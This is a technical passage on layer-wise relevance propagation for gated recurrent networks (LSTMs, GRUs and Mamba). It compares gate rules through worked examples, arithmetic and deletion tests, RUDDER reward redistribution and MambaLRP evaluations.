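3. Divide $R(c_t)$ between the two summands of the cell state. The old memory gets $\frac{f_t c_{t-1}}{c_t}R(c_t)$ and the new entry gets $\frac{i_t g_t}{c_t}R(c_t)$, with a stabiliser in both denominators.
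4. Pass the first share to $c_{t-1}$ and the second to $g_t$. The forget and input gates get nothing.
5. Divide $R(g_t)$ among the components of $x_t$, the components of $h_{t-1}$ and the bias, again with LRP-epsilon.
6. Move to step $t-1$ and repeat from point 2 until the first step is done.
7. Add up the relevance of the components of each $x_t$. If $x_t$ is a word's embedding, the vector that represents the word, the sum is the relevance of the word.

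*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) notes that the old cell state $c_{t-1}$ receives relevance by two routes. One share arrives through the forget product. The other goes from the candidate $g_t$ to $h_{t-1}$, then through the previous step's output product to $c_{t-1}$. An implementation has to add the two shares, and it is easy to overwrite one with the other by mistake.

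LRP-all assigns no relevance to the three gates, so the backward pass skips their linear maps and relevance reaches the inputs only through the candidates. The other three rules assign relevance to both the candidates and the gates, so the implementation must also propagate relevance through the gates' linear maps.

Biases deserve more attention here than in a feed-forward network, because the bias of the candidate takes a share of relevance at every step, and the losses can add up over a long sequence. The 2017 paper by Arras and colleagues uses a version of LRP-epsilon with a switch $\delta$ for this. For a neuron $k$ with $N$ inputs, bias $b_k$ and sum $z_k$, the message to input $j$ is

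$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk} + \frac{1}{N}\big(\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k) + \delta\, b_k\big)}{z_k + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k.$$

The stabiliser's share always goes back to the inputs, in equal parts. The bias's share is redistributed in the same way when $\delta = 1$, which makes conservation exact, but stays with the bias when $\delta = 0$. Arras and colleagues recommend $\delta = 0$, which did slightly better when they deleted words in order of relevance. Running the code once with $\delta = 1$ is still a useful check. If the accumulation step loses nothing to its own stabiliser, the word scores plus the relevance that reaches the initial states $h_0$ and $c_0$ must add up to the class score, and any gap means the code has a bug. The initial states belong in the sum even when they are zero, because at step 1 the components of $h_0$ still receive their equal parts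 of the bias's and stabiliser's shares.

Many text models are bidirectional. One LSTM reads the sentence forwards, another reads it backwards, and the final layer uses both results. Each LSTM gets its own backward pass, and a word's relevance is the sum of its scores from the two.

The whole explanation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however long the sequence is. Occlusion, which deletes one word at a time and records the change in the output, needs a separate forward pass for every word.

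### A worked example

In a small example, an LSTM with one memory cell processes a sequence of two steps. The products $i_t g_t$ are 0.4 at step 1 and 0.3 at step 2. The forget gate at step 2 is 0.5, so the cell state is $c_2 = 0.5 \cdot 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5$. The output gate is 0.8. To keep the numbers simple, we replace $\tanh(c_t)$ with $c_t$, so $h_2 = 0.8 \cdot 0.5 = 0.4$. A readout weight of 2 gives an output of 0.8.

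Under LRP-all, all 0.8 of the output's relevance passes to $h_2$ and then to the cell state. The retained memory contributed 0.2 of the cell state's 0.5 and the new entry contributed 0.3, so they receive 0.32 and 0.48. The gates receive no relevance, so these amounts pass in full to the signals $g_1$ and $g_2$, respectively.

Under LRP-half, the output gate keeps 0.4 and the cell state gets 0.4. The accumulation splits the cell state's 0.4 into 0.16 for the retained memory and 0.24 for the new entry. The forget gate keeps half of the 0.16, and the input gate of step 1 keeps half of the remaining 0.08, so $g_1$ gets 0.04. The input gate of step 2 keeps half of the 0.24, so $g_2$ gets 0.12. Together, the four gates keep $0.4 + 0.08 + 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.64$.

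The proportional rule requires the individual factors as well as their products. The table assumes that both input gates are 0.5, which makes the signals 0.8 and 0.6. All values are positive, so LRP-abs gives the same result as LRP-prop.

| Rule | Signal at step 1 | Signal at step 2 | All gates | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.80 |
| LRP-half | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
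| LRP-prop | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Every row sums to the output, so we can't use conservation to choose between them. Removing a signal is a more informative test. With the gates held fixed, setting $g_1$ to zero lowers the output by 0.32, and setting $g_2$ to zero lowers it by 0.48. These are the scores from LRP-all. However, the test favours LRP-all by construction because it holds the gates fixed. Closing the output gate would remove all 0.8 of the output, but LRP-all assigns that gate zero relevance.

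The relevance of 0.64 that LRP-half leaves on the gates still has to be propagated to the inputs, and this step can greatly inflate the scores. The forget gate in the example has a value of 0.5, which a sigmoid returns only when its input is zero, so the gate's weighted sum is exactly zero. If that zero comes from contributions of 1 and −1, LRP-epsilon with $\epsilon = 0.001$ turns the gate's relevance of 0.08 into scores of 80 and −80. This happens because LRP divides a neuron's relevance by its weighted sum, on the assumption that a neuron with a sum of zero is inactive, but a gate with a sum of zero is half open.

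### How forget gates shrink early relevance

The worked example gave step 1 less relevance than step 2 even though its product was larger. The forget gate is responsible. Write $p_t = i_t g_t$ for the new entry at step $t$, and start from $c_0 = 0$. Substituting the equation for the cell state into itself gives

$$c_T = p_T + f_T\,p_{T-1} + f_T f_{T-1}\,p_{T-2} + \dots + (f_T f_{T-1}\cdots f_2)\,p_1.$$

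The final memory is a sum with one term per step, and proportional division gives each term its share:

$$R(p_t) = \Big(\prod_{\tau=t+1}^{T} f_\tau\Big)\; p_t\; \frac{R(c_T)}{c_T}.$$

The last factor is the same for all steps. In the example it is $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$, and step 1 gets $0.5 \cdot 0.4 \cdot 1.6 = 0.32$, as before. The middle factor gives the score its sign relative to the other steps. The first factor is a product of forget gates, and it shrinks exponentially unless the gates are very close to 1. If every forget gate is 0.9, an entry keeps 35% of its weight after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50. If every gate is 0.99, it keeps 90% after 10 steps and 61% after 50.

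Little relevance reaches an early word because little of that word's entry remains in the memory, so this decay is not a flaw in LRP. If all forget gates equal 1, the decay disappears and each step gets its share of the sum, $p_t / \sum_\tau p_\tau$. Arjona-Medina and colleagues derive this formula for an LSTM without forget gates.

LRP-half halves the relevance at every forget product on the way back, whatever the value of the gate. After ten steps back, this alone leaves less than a thousandth of the relevance on the direct path, even if the network has kept the memory perfectly. The rest goes to the forget gates of the later steps.

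As Arras and colleagues acknowledge, the formula also makes the simplifying assumption that the candidate $g_t$ depends only on the current input. In a standard LSTM the candidate also depends on $h_{t-1}$, so part of the relevance of $p_t$ flows back through $h_{t-1}$ and bypasses the forget gate of step $t$. An early word can therefore receive more relevance than the product of forget gates alone would give it.

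In the 2017 paper, Arras and colleagues measured where relevance falls in 1,104 sentences from film reviews, each at least 19 words long, using a bidirectional LSTM. Forgetting alone should concentrate relevance at the end of the sentence in the forward LSTM and at the beginning in the backward one, making the total roughly symmetric. They found this pattern only when explaining the class "neutral". For the four classes that express a sentiment, most of the relevance was in the second half of the sentence. They suggest that reviewers tend to put their strong judgements last. If so, the scores reflect the content of the sentences as well as each word's distance from the last step.

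### Gated recurrent units

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative of the LSTM, with no separate cell state and no output gate. It has an update gate $u_t$ and a reset gate $r_t$, both sigmoids, and computes

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + r_t \odot (U h_{t-1}) + b\big), \qquad h_t = (1-u_t)\odot h_{t-1} + u_t \odot \tilde h_t.$$

The same three operations appear again, so the same rules apply. The only difference is that one gate is $1 - u_t$. Arras and colleagues allow for this in their definition of LRP-all, and the Taylor argument still holds because $1 - \sigma(z) = \sigma(-z)$, which is also a sigmoid and never reaches zero.

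The backward pass first divides $R(h_t)$ between the two summands of $h_t$. Suppose $u_t = 0.25$, $h_{t-1} = 0.4$ and $\tilde h_t = 0.8$. The summands are $(1-u_t)h_{t-1} = 0.3$ and $u_t \tilde h_t = 0.2$, so the old state gets 60% of the relevance and the candidate gets 40%. The candidate's share is then split among the input, the bias and the reset product. LRP-all sends the reset product's share through $U$ to $h_{t-1}$, so the old state again receives relevance by two routes. *Explaining Dynamic Graph Neural Networks via Relevance Back-propagation* (2022) follows this scheme for a network that runs a GRU over a graph that changes with time.

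LRP-prop can also be applied to GRUs, and Ding and colleagues originally used it on a GRU translation model. LRP-all seems to have become the more common choice. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks via Memory Backtracking* (2026) describes it as widely adopted and gives the usual reason, that a gate controls the flow of information but is not information itself. In a GRU, the product of the terms $1 - u_t$ shrinks early relevance, so a unit that updates its state heavily at every step passes little relevance directly back to the beginning of the sequence.

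## Testing a gate rule, and handling gates that carry information

All four rules for a gated product conserve relevance, so choosing between them requires evidence about what the network computes. On real text, nobody knows the correct explanation, and an odd score may come from a bad rule or from a network that learned something odd. Arras and colleagues therefore started with a task so simple that they could write down the correct relevances in advance.

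### The arithmetic test

An LSTM reads a sequence of numbers and has to add two of them, or subtract the second from the first. Each input is a vector with two components. At most steps the number is in the first component, but at two random steps, $a$ and $b$, it is in the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix} n_1 & 0 & n_3 & 0 & n_5 \\ 0 & n_2 & 0 & n_4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $a = 2$ and $b = 4$, so the correct output is $n_2 + n_4$ or $n_2 - n_4$. Older versions of the task marked the two numbers with separate inputs. Arras and colleagues dropped these markers because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should receive. In their version, a correct explanation assigns $n_a$ to step $a$, $n_b$ or $-n_b$ to step $b$, and zero to the other steps.

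Each LSTM has a single memory cell and 17 trainable parameters. For each task, Arras and colleagues trained 50 of them on sequences of 4 to 10 steps, to a mean squared error below $10^{-4}$. They then explained the outputs for 2,500 new sequences of 13 or 14 steps and correlated the relevance of steps $a$ and $b$ with the two numbers.

The comparison includes occlusion, which here sets one input at a time to zero, and contextual decomposition, a method Murdoch and colleagues designed for LSTMs. Contextual decomposition replaces the activation functions with linear approximations to split the final state into a part due to a chosen word and a part due to everything else. All figures in the table are percentages averaged over the 50 networks.

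| Method | Addition: correlation with $n_a$, $n_b$ | Subtraction: correlation with $n_a$, $n_b$ | Subtraction: relevance on steps $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 100.0, 100.0 | 98.5, −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient × Input | 100.0, 100.0 | 97.9, −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 100.0, 100.0 | 99.0, −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0, 100.0 | −25.9, −50.0 | 49.4 |
| LRP-half | 29.0, 51.5 | 7.7, −28.9 | 42.3 |
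| LRP-abs | 7.0, 12.4 | 1.2, −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP-prop | 0.8, 10.1 | 3.1, −8.4 | 15.0 |

Subtraction is a harder test than addition because the network has to store which number came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because the networks were trained only on inputs with two relevant numbers and behave unpredictably when one is missing. For contextual decomposition, they suspect that the linear approximation is inaccurate when the gates are saturated (almost fully open or closed).

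They don't explain the failures of the other three LRP rules. In the subtraction task, LRP-prop and LRP-abs put no more relevance on the two correct steps than an even spread would, since two steps out of 13 or 14 make up about 15% of a sequence. The forget gates are a likely cause. At every step after $a$, the network multiplies its memory by a forget gate. These rules give that gate some relevance, which then flows back to the irrelevant number at that step.

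Gradient × Input also succeeds in this test, even though it counts a gated product twice if both factors depend on the input. Its scores add up to the output almost exactly, which suggests that the gates in these networks hardly vary with the size of the numbers, though they may still switch between open and closed. If so, the test covers the case that suits LRP-all best. Arras and colleagues regard passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a method to be trustworthy.

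### Removing words from film reviews

In the second test, which uses real text, Arras and colleagues took a bidirectional LSTM that sorts film-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive, and explained its score for the true class on 1,849 test sentences of at least ten words. They then deleted up to three words per sentence. In correctly classified sentences, they deleted the most relevant words first, which should make the network misclassify them. In misclassified sentences, they deleted the least relevant words first, which should remove evidence against the true class and correct the mistake.

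The table gives the resulting change in accuracy on a scale where deleting random words scores 0 and deleting words according to the form of occlusion that measures the change in class probability scores 100. This form of occlusion does almost the same thing as the test itself, so 100 is roughly the best score one can expect.

| Method | Correct sentences, most relevant words first | Misclassified sentences, least relevant words first |
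|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, class probability | 100 | 100 |
| LRP-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, class score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × Input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP-prop | 15 | 11 |
| LRP-abs | −1 | −1 |
| LRP-half | −3 | 3 |

The standard deviations reach almost 16 points in the first column, so the differences among the top four methods there mean little. But the gap between LRP-all and the other gate rules is far too large to be noise. LRP-all also clearly beats Gradient × Input on this larger network, although the two were almost equal on the arithmetic test.

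LRP-all does only half as well as the best method on misclassified sentences, but the gate rule is probably not the cause. Occlusion drops from 100 to 50 when it measures the class score instead of the probability, which Arras and colleagues attribute to the score ignoring the other classes. LRP-all also explains the class score, and its result is also close to 50. Explaining the log-odds instead might close part of the gap, but they did not test this.

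The experiment has two limitations. The classifier gets only 46.3% of sentences right when choosing among all five classes. Deleting words leaves broken sentences unlike those in the training data, although replacing the words with zero vectors gave similar results.

For individual predictions, Arras and colleagues recommend explaining the predicted class rather than the true class. They examined 213 two-word phrases, such as "never" followed by a positive word, that the LSTM classified as negative. When they explained the negative class, the negation had an average relevance of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. A person would also say that the negation supports the negative class and the positive word counts against it. But they kept only phrases where the network had handled the negation correctly, so this is more an illustration than a test.

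### Finding the subject of a verb

Subject-verb agreement allows a test on intact sentences. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the verb is singular because "link" is, so a network that predicts the verb's number from the preceding words should rely mostly on "link". Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, checked how often the most relevant word was the subject. Their version of LRP treats gates as weights, which amounts to LRP-all.

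On sentences that an LSTM classified correctly, LRP picked the subject 86% of the time. Occluding single words did equally well, and Gradient × Input reached 73%. Always choosing the word just before the verb would give 66%, and random choice 27%. When the LSTM predicted the wrong grammatical number, LRP's top word was a noun with that number in 52% of cases, compared with 12% for random choice. So the scores seem to reflect how the network reached its prediction, even when the prediction is wrong.

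Poerner and colleagues also built artificial documents by joining ten sentences from different sources, and checked whether the word rated most relevant came from a source with the predicted topic. On newsgroup posts classified by an LSTM, LRP succeeded 79% of the time, Gradient × Input 59% and random choice 22%. On a smaller set of posts, where people had marked the relevant words by hand, the gap was much wider, at 74% to 14%. These experiments support LRP-all as a working method, but none compares it with another gate rule. The evidence that it beats other rules comes from the arithmetic and deletion tests.

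The results are less clear for a larger network. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* uses LRP, with the same treatment of gates, to explain the difference between a language model's scores for the singular and plural verb forms. The model has two LSTM layers of 650 units each. How often the subject was the most relevant word ranged from 65% of cases in the simplest sentences to 16% in sentences such as "The officers that the parents hate laugh", where a clause with its own subject separates the main subject from its verb.

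A low figure doesn't always count against the explanation. In sentences like "The farmers smile and swim", the model predicted the second verb's number correctly 99% of the time, but the subject was the most relevant word in only 25% of cases. The first verb has the same number as the second, so the model can reasonably rely on it instead. The agreement test works only if no word other than the subject indicates the verb's number.

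The results are more troubling for the simplest sentences, which have just two words before the verb, as in "The senators laugh". Picking one of those words at random would find the subject half the time. The model always got the verb right, yet "the" received more relevance than the noun in about a third of cases, even though it doesn't show whether the noun is singular or plural. The paper suggests that the article adjusts the size, and sometimes the direction, of the noun's contribution. We can't tell from the scores alone whether this is right or whether the noun also acts through the gates, where LRP-all can't give it credit.

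### When a gate carries the information

LRP-all assumes that gates only regulate how much of a signal passes, but training doesn't force a network to use them that way. Suppose a candidate is always 0.5 because of its bias, while the input gate is 0.6 for a small input number and 0.8 for a large one. The new entry in memory is then 0.3 or 0.4, and it depends on the input number only through the gate. LRP-all assigns all the relevance to the candidate, which passes it to its bias, so the input number receives none.

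In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues report that LRP-all gives worse results on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM has more memory cells, though they give no figures. They suspect that the gates then store some of the numbers' values. The same can happen in the addition task if all the numbers are positive. A sigmoid gate is never negative, so it can't represent a number's sign, and the mixed signs in the original task force the network to use the candidate.

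They also built a task in which one event matters only because it makes others count. An agent moves left or right along a line and can pick up a Moneybag and Coins. Only Coins collected after the Moneybag earn a reward, which the agent receives at the end of the episode. An LSTM learned to predict this reward from the sequence of states and actions. It stored the Moneybag in memory and used this to open the input gate of a Coin counter.

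LRP-all assigned relevance to the Coins but none to the Moneybag. LRP-prop and LRP-half both assigned relevance to the Moneybag and to the moves that led to it. A simplified network shows why, with output $m \cdot c$, where $m$ is 1 if the agent has the Moneybag and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of Coins it collects afterwards. If the agent has the Moneybag and collects three Coins, the output is 3. Removing either the Moneybag or all the Coins would reduce the output to zero, yet LRP-all gives 3 to the Coins and 0 to the Moneybag. An equal split gives 1.5 to each.

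LRP-all correctly identifies which Coins earned the reward, so it is good enough for that question. It does not help explain why the same Coins earned nothing in another episode.

This is weaker evidence than the deletion test, because Arras and colleagues show individual sequences and don't measure how often each rule succeeds. They also use a redesigned cell with a sigmoid signal, to which the Taylor argument for LRP-all doesn't apply. Still, LRP-all will miss any event that acts only through a gate, whatever the signal's activation function.

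### Turning relevance into rewards

The Moneybag task comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns which actions lead to rewards. If the reward arrives long after the action that earned it, learning can be extremely slow. RUDDER, the method by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, redistributes the reward over the earlier steps:

1. An LSTM learns to predict an episode's return, its total reward, from the whole sequence of states and actions.
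2. An attribution method divides the prediction among the steps.
3. Each step's share becomes its new reward, and the agent learns from these rewards instead of the delayed one.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same under any redistribution that preserves each episode's total reward. A poor attribution therefore slows learning but doesn't change what the agent should learn. In the ideal case, each action gets its full credit immediately, and the agent only has to average the rewards that follow each action.

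Conservation matters in RUDDER because, if the steps' shares don't add up to the actual return, the method adds the difference as an extra reward at the end. Any relevance that LRP leaves on biases or stabilisers would therefore become a delayed reward again.

LRP is only one of three attribution methods that they consider, and they prefer a simpler one. They train the LSTM to predict the final return at every step, and give each step the change in the prediction:

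$$h_t = F(x_1,\dots,x_t) - F(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If the predicted return rises from 1 to 3 when the agent picks up the Moneybag, that step gets a reward of 2. The reward is the same whether the network stores the event in a gate or a signal. LRP and Integrated Gradients, the third method, also use information from later in the sequence to score a step, which can make the new rewards vary a lot between episodes.

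All of RUDDER's experiments use these differences. It had higher final scores than its baseline on 29 of 52 Atari games, but this is evidence for redistributing rewards, not for LRP. The Moneybag experiment did use LRP, but Arras and colleagues only compared the relevance scores and did not train an agent on them. The differences can't always replace LRP, because they need a network that makes sensible predictions from incomplete sequences, which a sentence classifier trained only on whole sentences may not do.

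### Cells redesigned for LRP

If the gates make an LSTM hard to explain, one option is to train a network with simpler cells. Arras et al. and Arjona-Medina et al. propose several changes that can be combined. The drawbacks in the table follow mostly from the cell's equations.

| Change | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the forget gate at 1 | Early relevance no longer fades | The cell can't erase anything |
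| Make the candidate positive, with a scaled sigmoid | Entries in memory can't cancel, so dividing relevance among them is stable | The memory can only grow, and the Taylor argument for LRP-all no longer holds |
| Connect the candidate only to the current input | Its relevance goes straight to that input | The candidate can't take context into account |
| Cut the input and output gates off from the current input | The current input can act only through the candidate | The gates react one step late |
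| Remove the output gate | Later inputs can't hide or reveal what the cell has stored | The cell can't hold information back until it is needed |

A memory that only grows tends to drift upwards, so the design also gives the candidate and the input gate negative biases, typically between −1 and −5. These biases cause problems if the gate receives relevance. Suppose other cells contribute 5 to a gate's weighted sum and its bias contributes −3. The sum is 2, so LRP-0 turns a gate relevance of 1 into 2.5 for the other cells and −1.5 for the bias. At the first step there are no earlier cell outputs, so the bias receives the gate's entire share. This is consistent with what Arras and colleagues observed in the Moneybag task, where a little relevance remained at the input gate of the first step.

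Gates that are cut off from the input can still carry information, because they receive the outputs of other cells. The Moneybag network learned to use its input gate this way. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that explanations may be inconsistent if a network uses its gates but LRP gives them no relevance.

The most radical version removes all the gates. The memory then becomes a sum of one term per step, which LRP can divide without a rule for products. Arras and colleagues say that such a network can still solve sequential problems. However, each term depends only on the input at its own step, so the order of the inputs doesn't affect the final memory. This network therefore can't learn the subtraction task unless the inputs indicate their position.

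It is unclear how much accuracy the redesigned cells lose in general. Arras and colleagues expect that they can often solve the same problems as a standard LSTM, perhaps with more memory cells, but leave the question to future work. The networks RUDDER used for its small artificial tasks worked well without forget or output gates. This is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence for language tasks, where forgetting may be more useful.

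### Choosing a rule

LRP-half found the Moneybag in a redesigned cell, but did no better than chance at ranking words for a standard LSTM. The choice of rule should therefore depend on both the cell and what the network has learned to do with its gates. The following procedure is a reasonable way to choose, although nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

1. **Check the signal's activation function.** If the signal can be zero, as with tanh, ReLU or no activation function, start with LRP-all. If it is a sigmoid, run LRP-half alongside it and treat neither as the default.
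2. **Find out whether the gates carry information.** Delete an input and record the new output. Then delete it again while holding all the gates at their original values. LRP-all treats the gates as fixed, so it will miss whatever accounts for the difference between the two results. In the simplified Moneybag example, deleting the Moneybag lowers the output from 3 to 0, but with the gates held fixed the output stays at 3. A large amount of relevance on the candidates' biases is another warning sign.
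3. **Run a test with a known answer at a realistic size.** Success with one memory cell doesn't carry over to a larger network. Train a network with as many cells as the real one on subtraction, or on a task in which one event switches others on, and see which rule recovers the answer.
4. **Delete inputs from real data in order of relevance.** Compare the rules with random deletion and with occlusion. For a standard LSTM, don't replace LRP-all with another rule unless that rule wins here.
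5. **If the gates turn out to matter, decide whether retraining is an option.** If it isn't, keep LRP-all, state that its scores take the gates as given, and use occlusion to check any events that might act as switches. If it is, train a redesigned cell, use a rule that gives the gates some relevance, and report how much accuracy the change cost. The new explanations then apply only to the new network.

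## Explaining gated state-space models such as Mamba

Gu and Dao introduced the sequence model Mamba in 2023. Like an LSTM, it reads a sequence one element at a time and multiplies signals by numbers that depend on the input, so explaining it again requires deciding how to treat gates. Its running time grows linearly with sequence length, while a transformer's grows quadratically, which makes Mamba attractive for long texts and large images.

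The core of a Mamba block is a selective state-space model, which computes

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

from the input $x_t$ and the previous state $h_{t-1}$. "Selective" means that the coefficients $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input, so the model can keep some elements and ignore others. Once these coefficients are fixed, the recurrence is linear and the output is a sum with one term per input so far:

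$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} C_t\,(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1})\,B_s x_s.$$

The products of $A$ serve the same function as the forget gates in an LSTM. A second branch applies a linear layer and an activation function to the block's input to compute an output gate. The block then multiplies $y_t$ by this gate.

### Where Gradient × Input miscounts

In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied Gradient × Input to each component of Mamba and found that relevance was not conserved in the SiLU activation function, the selective recurrence or the output gate. They restored conservation in all three by treating part of the computation as constant in the backward pass, which does not change the model's predictions.

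SiLU computes $y = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, so $x$ enters twice. The product rule gives

$$x\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,y + \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\sigma'(x)\,x^2.$$

The first term is the relevance of $y$, and the second is an error. If $f = y$ and $x = 2$, the output is 1.76 but Gradient × Input assigns 2.18. At $x = -2$, the output is −0.24 but the score is 0.18, so the sign is also wrong. Holding $\sigma(x)$ constant removes the second term, so relevance passes through SiLU unchanged.

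The recurrence has a similar problem because its coefficients also depend on $x_t$. Suppose the old state is zero, $B_t = 0.5x_t$ and $x_t = 2$. The new state is $0.5 \cdot 2^2 = 2$, but Gradient × Input gives $x_t$ a score of 4. If $B_t$ is treated as a constant equal to 1, the score is 2.

In general, $h_{t-1}$ feeds both the next state and the output $y_{t-1}$, so conservation requires

$$R(x_t) + R(h_{t-1}) = R(h_t) + R(y_{t-1}).$$

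Gradient × Input adds terms of the form $\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_t}\frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial x_t}x_t$, where $\theta_t$ stands for the coefficients. These terms vanish if the coefficients are held constant. The relevance of $h_t$ then splits between $A_t h_{t-1}$ and $B_t x_t$ in proportion to their values, as in an LSTM's cell state.

The output gate computes $y = z_A z_B$, where $z_A$ comes from the recurrence and $z_B$ is the gate. After the first two repairs, and without biases, both factors are linear in the block's input. Their product therefore has degree 2, and Gradient × Input counts it twice. The repair rewrites the product as

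$$y = \tfrac12\, z_A z_B + \tfrac12\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{const}}.$$

This leaves its value unchanged but halves its derivative, so the gate and the signal each receive half of the relevance.

In code, each repair uses a "detach" operation, which makes the software treat a quantity as a constant when it computes derivatives. The normalisation layers need a similar repair. Ordinary Gradient × Input on the modified model then gives the MambaLRP scores. These add up to the output only approximately, because biases still absorb some relevance.

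### Why the gate gets half

The signal-take-all rule would assign no relevance to Mamba's output gate. The Taylor argument for this rule assumes that the gate never reaches zero, but Mamba's output gate ends in SiLU, which is zero when its input is zero and has no upper limit. Either the gate or the signal can therefore make their product zero, so the Taylor argument no longer justifies assigning all the relevance to the signal.

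Rezaei Jafari and colleagues give a different reason. Halving the derivative keeps its direction, while holding the gate constant discards everything that flows through the gate.

MambaLRP still uses signal-take-all elsewhere. Inside SiLU, it assigns all the relevance to $x$ and none to $\sigma(x)$, and in the recurrence it assigns all the relevance to the input and the state and none to the coefficients. The Taylor argument supports this for $\sigma(x)$ and the exponential $A_t$, which cannot be zero, but not for $B_t$ and $C_t$, which can. If an input matters only because it changes $B_t$ or $C_t$, MambaLRP will miss it, just as LRP-all missed the Moneybag.

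The choice of gate rule also affects how much relevance reaches earlier inputs. Suppose the old state contributes 1 to $h_t$, the current input contributes 3, $C_t$ is 0.5 and the gate is 1.5. The block's output is $0.5 \cdot 4 \cdot 1.5 = 3$. Signal-take-all assigns 0.75 to the old state and 2.25 to the current input. The equal split assigns 1.5 to the gate, 0.375 to the old state and 1.125 to the current input. Since the gate depends only on the current position, the equal split reduces the past's share of the relevance from a quarter to an eighth.

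### Deletion tests

In 2024, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on language models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on Vim-S, a version of Mamba for images. They ran the removal test twice, once starting with the most relevant inputs and once with the least relevant, and measured the predicted class's score as they removed inputs. The result is the difference between the areas under the two score curves. Higher is better, and a random order scores about zero.

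The table shows results for the largest language model on film reviews (SST-2) and short biographies sorted by medical occupation, and for Vim-S on ImageNet photographs. Attention rollout and MambaAttr treat the recurrence as a form of attention, while SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. "Basic LRP" uses LRP-0 and a rule for normalisation layers, without the three repairs.

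| Method | Film reviews | Biographies | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | −0.04 | −1.43 | −0.02 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −1.91 | 0.21 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 1.94 | 1.22 |
| Attention rollout | 0.45 | 2.24 | 2.43 |
| MambaAttr | 0.34 | 5.33 | 2.68 |
| Basic LRP | 0.82 | 5.31 | 2.55 |
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 7.08 | 4.72 |

MambaLRP scored highest on all the data sets and models tested, though sometimes by a small margin. On tweets labelled by emotion, it scored 5.40 with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, compared with 5.20 for basic LRP. On the smallest model, it took 0.03 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.97 for Integrated Gradients.

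They then removed or changed one repair at a time, using the smallest language model for the film reviews.

| Version | Film reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three repairs | 1.98 | 4.72 |
| No SiLU repair | 1.94 | 4.62 |
| No gate repair | 1.72 | 4.02 |
| Signal-take-all at the output gate | 1.58 | 3.59 |
| No recurrence repair | 0.58 | 0.14 |

The recurrence repair matters most, by a wide margin. For the gate, signal-take-all removes the double counting but surprisingly scored lower than leaving it in place, so conservation alone can't explain why the equal split works.

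A likely explanation is that the equal split only rescales the derivative. If all information passed through the gate, halving the derivative would scale every score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. But Mamba also has a connection that carries information around each block. The equal split corrects the balance between the routes through and around the block without changing the ranking within either, while signal-take-all removes one of the routes through the block.

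### Tests by other researchers

Evidence from other groups is less favourable to MambaLRP. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) trained Mamba models to copy a sequence, so they knew which input each output came from. They measured how often an explanation ranked a correct input above an incorrect one, where chance is 0.5. MambaLRP scored 0.40, while the other methods scored between 0.83 and 0.88. However, MambaLRP's top-ranked inputs included about as many correct ones as those of the two attention-based methods.

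Pitorro and Treviso were testing their own rival method, and their test assumes that the model uses only the copied element. Still, a score below chance is a reason to test MambaLRP on a task with a known answer before using it to trace individual tokens. They also note that MambaLRP is defined only for the first version of Mamba. Mamba-2 has a simpler recurrence and an extra normalisation layer after the gate.

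Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, address the missing credit for the coefficients. They explain the difference between the class score of an image and that of a reference image. If a product $ab$ has the reference values $a_0$ and $b_0$, and $\Delta$ stands for the change from the reference, their rule is

$$R_a = b_0\,\Delta a + \tfrac12\,\Delta a\,\Delta b, \qquad R_b = a_0\,\Delta b + \tfrac12\,\Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

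Under this rule, the two gate rules correspond to different choices of reference point. If both reference values are zero, each factor gets half of the product. If the signal $a$ is zero at the reference but the gate $b$ has the same value as for the actual input, the signal gets the whole product.

In this preprint, MambaLIFT beat MambaLRP on two sizes of VMamba, another image model, when Kakati and Puhan replaced deleted pixels with the mean colour. When they used blurred pixels instead, the two methods were equivalent on the larger model, and MambaLIFT was no worse on the smaller one. Crediting the coefficients may therefore help, but the evidence depends on what replaces the deleted pixels.

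### What the explanations revealed about Mamba

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used MambaLRP to look for gender bias in the biography classifier. For the class "nurse", gendered words made up 5.8% of the five most relevant tokens in the smallest model and 4.2% in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Published figures for older language models were 24% for GPT-2, 11% for T5 and 6% for RoBERTa. This suggests that the Mamba models rely less on gender than GPT-2 does, but the difference from RoBERTa is negligible.

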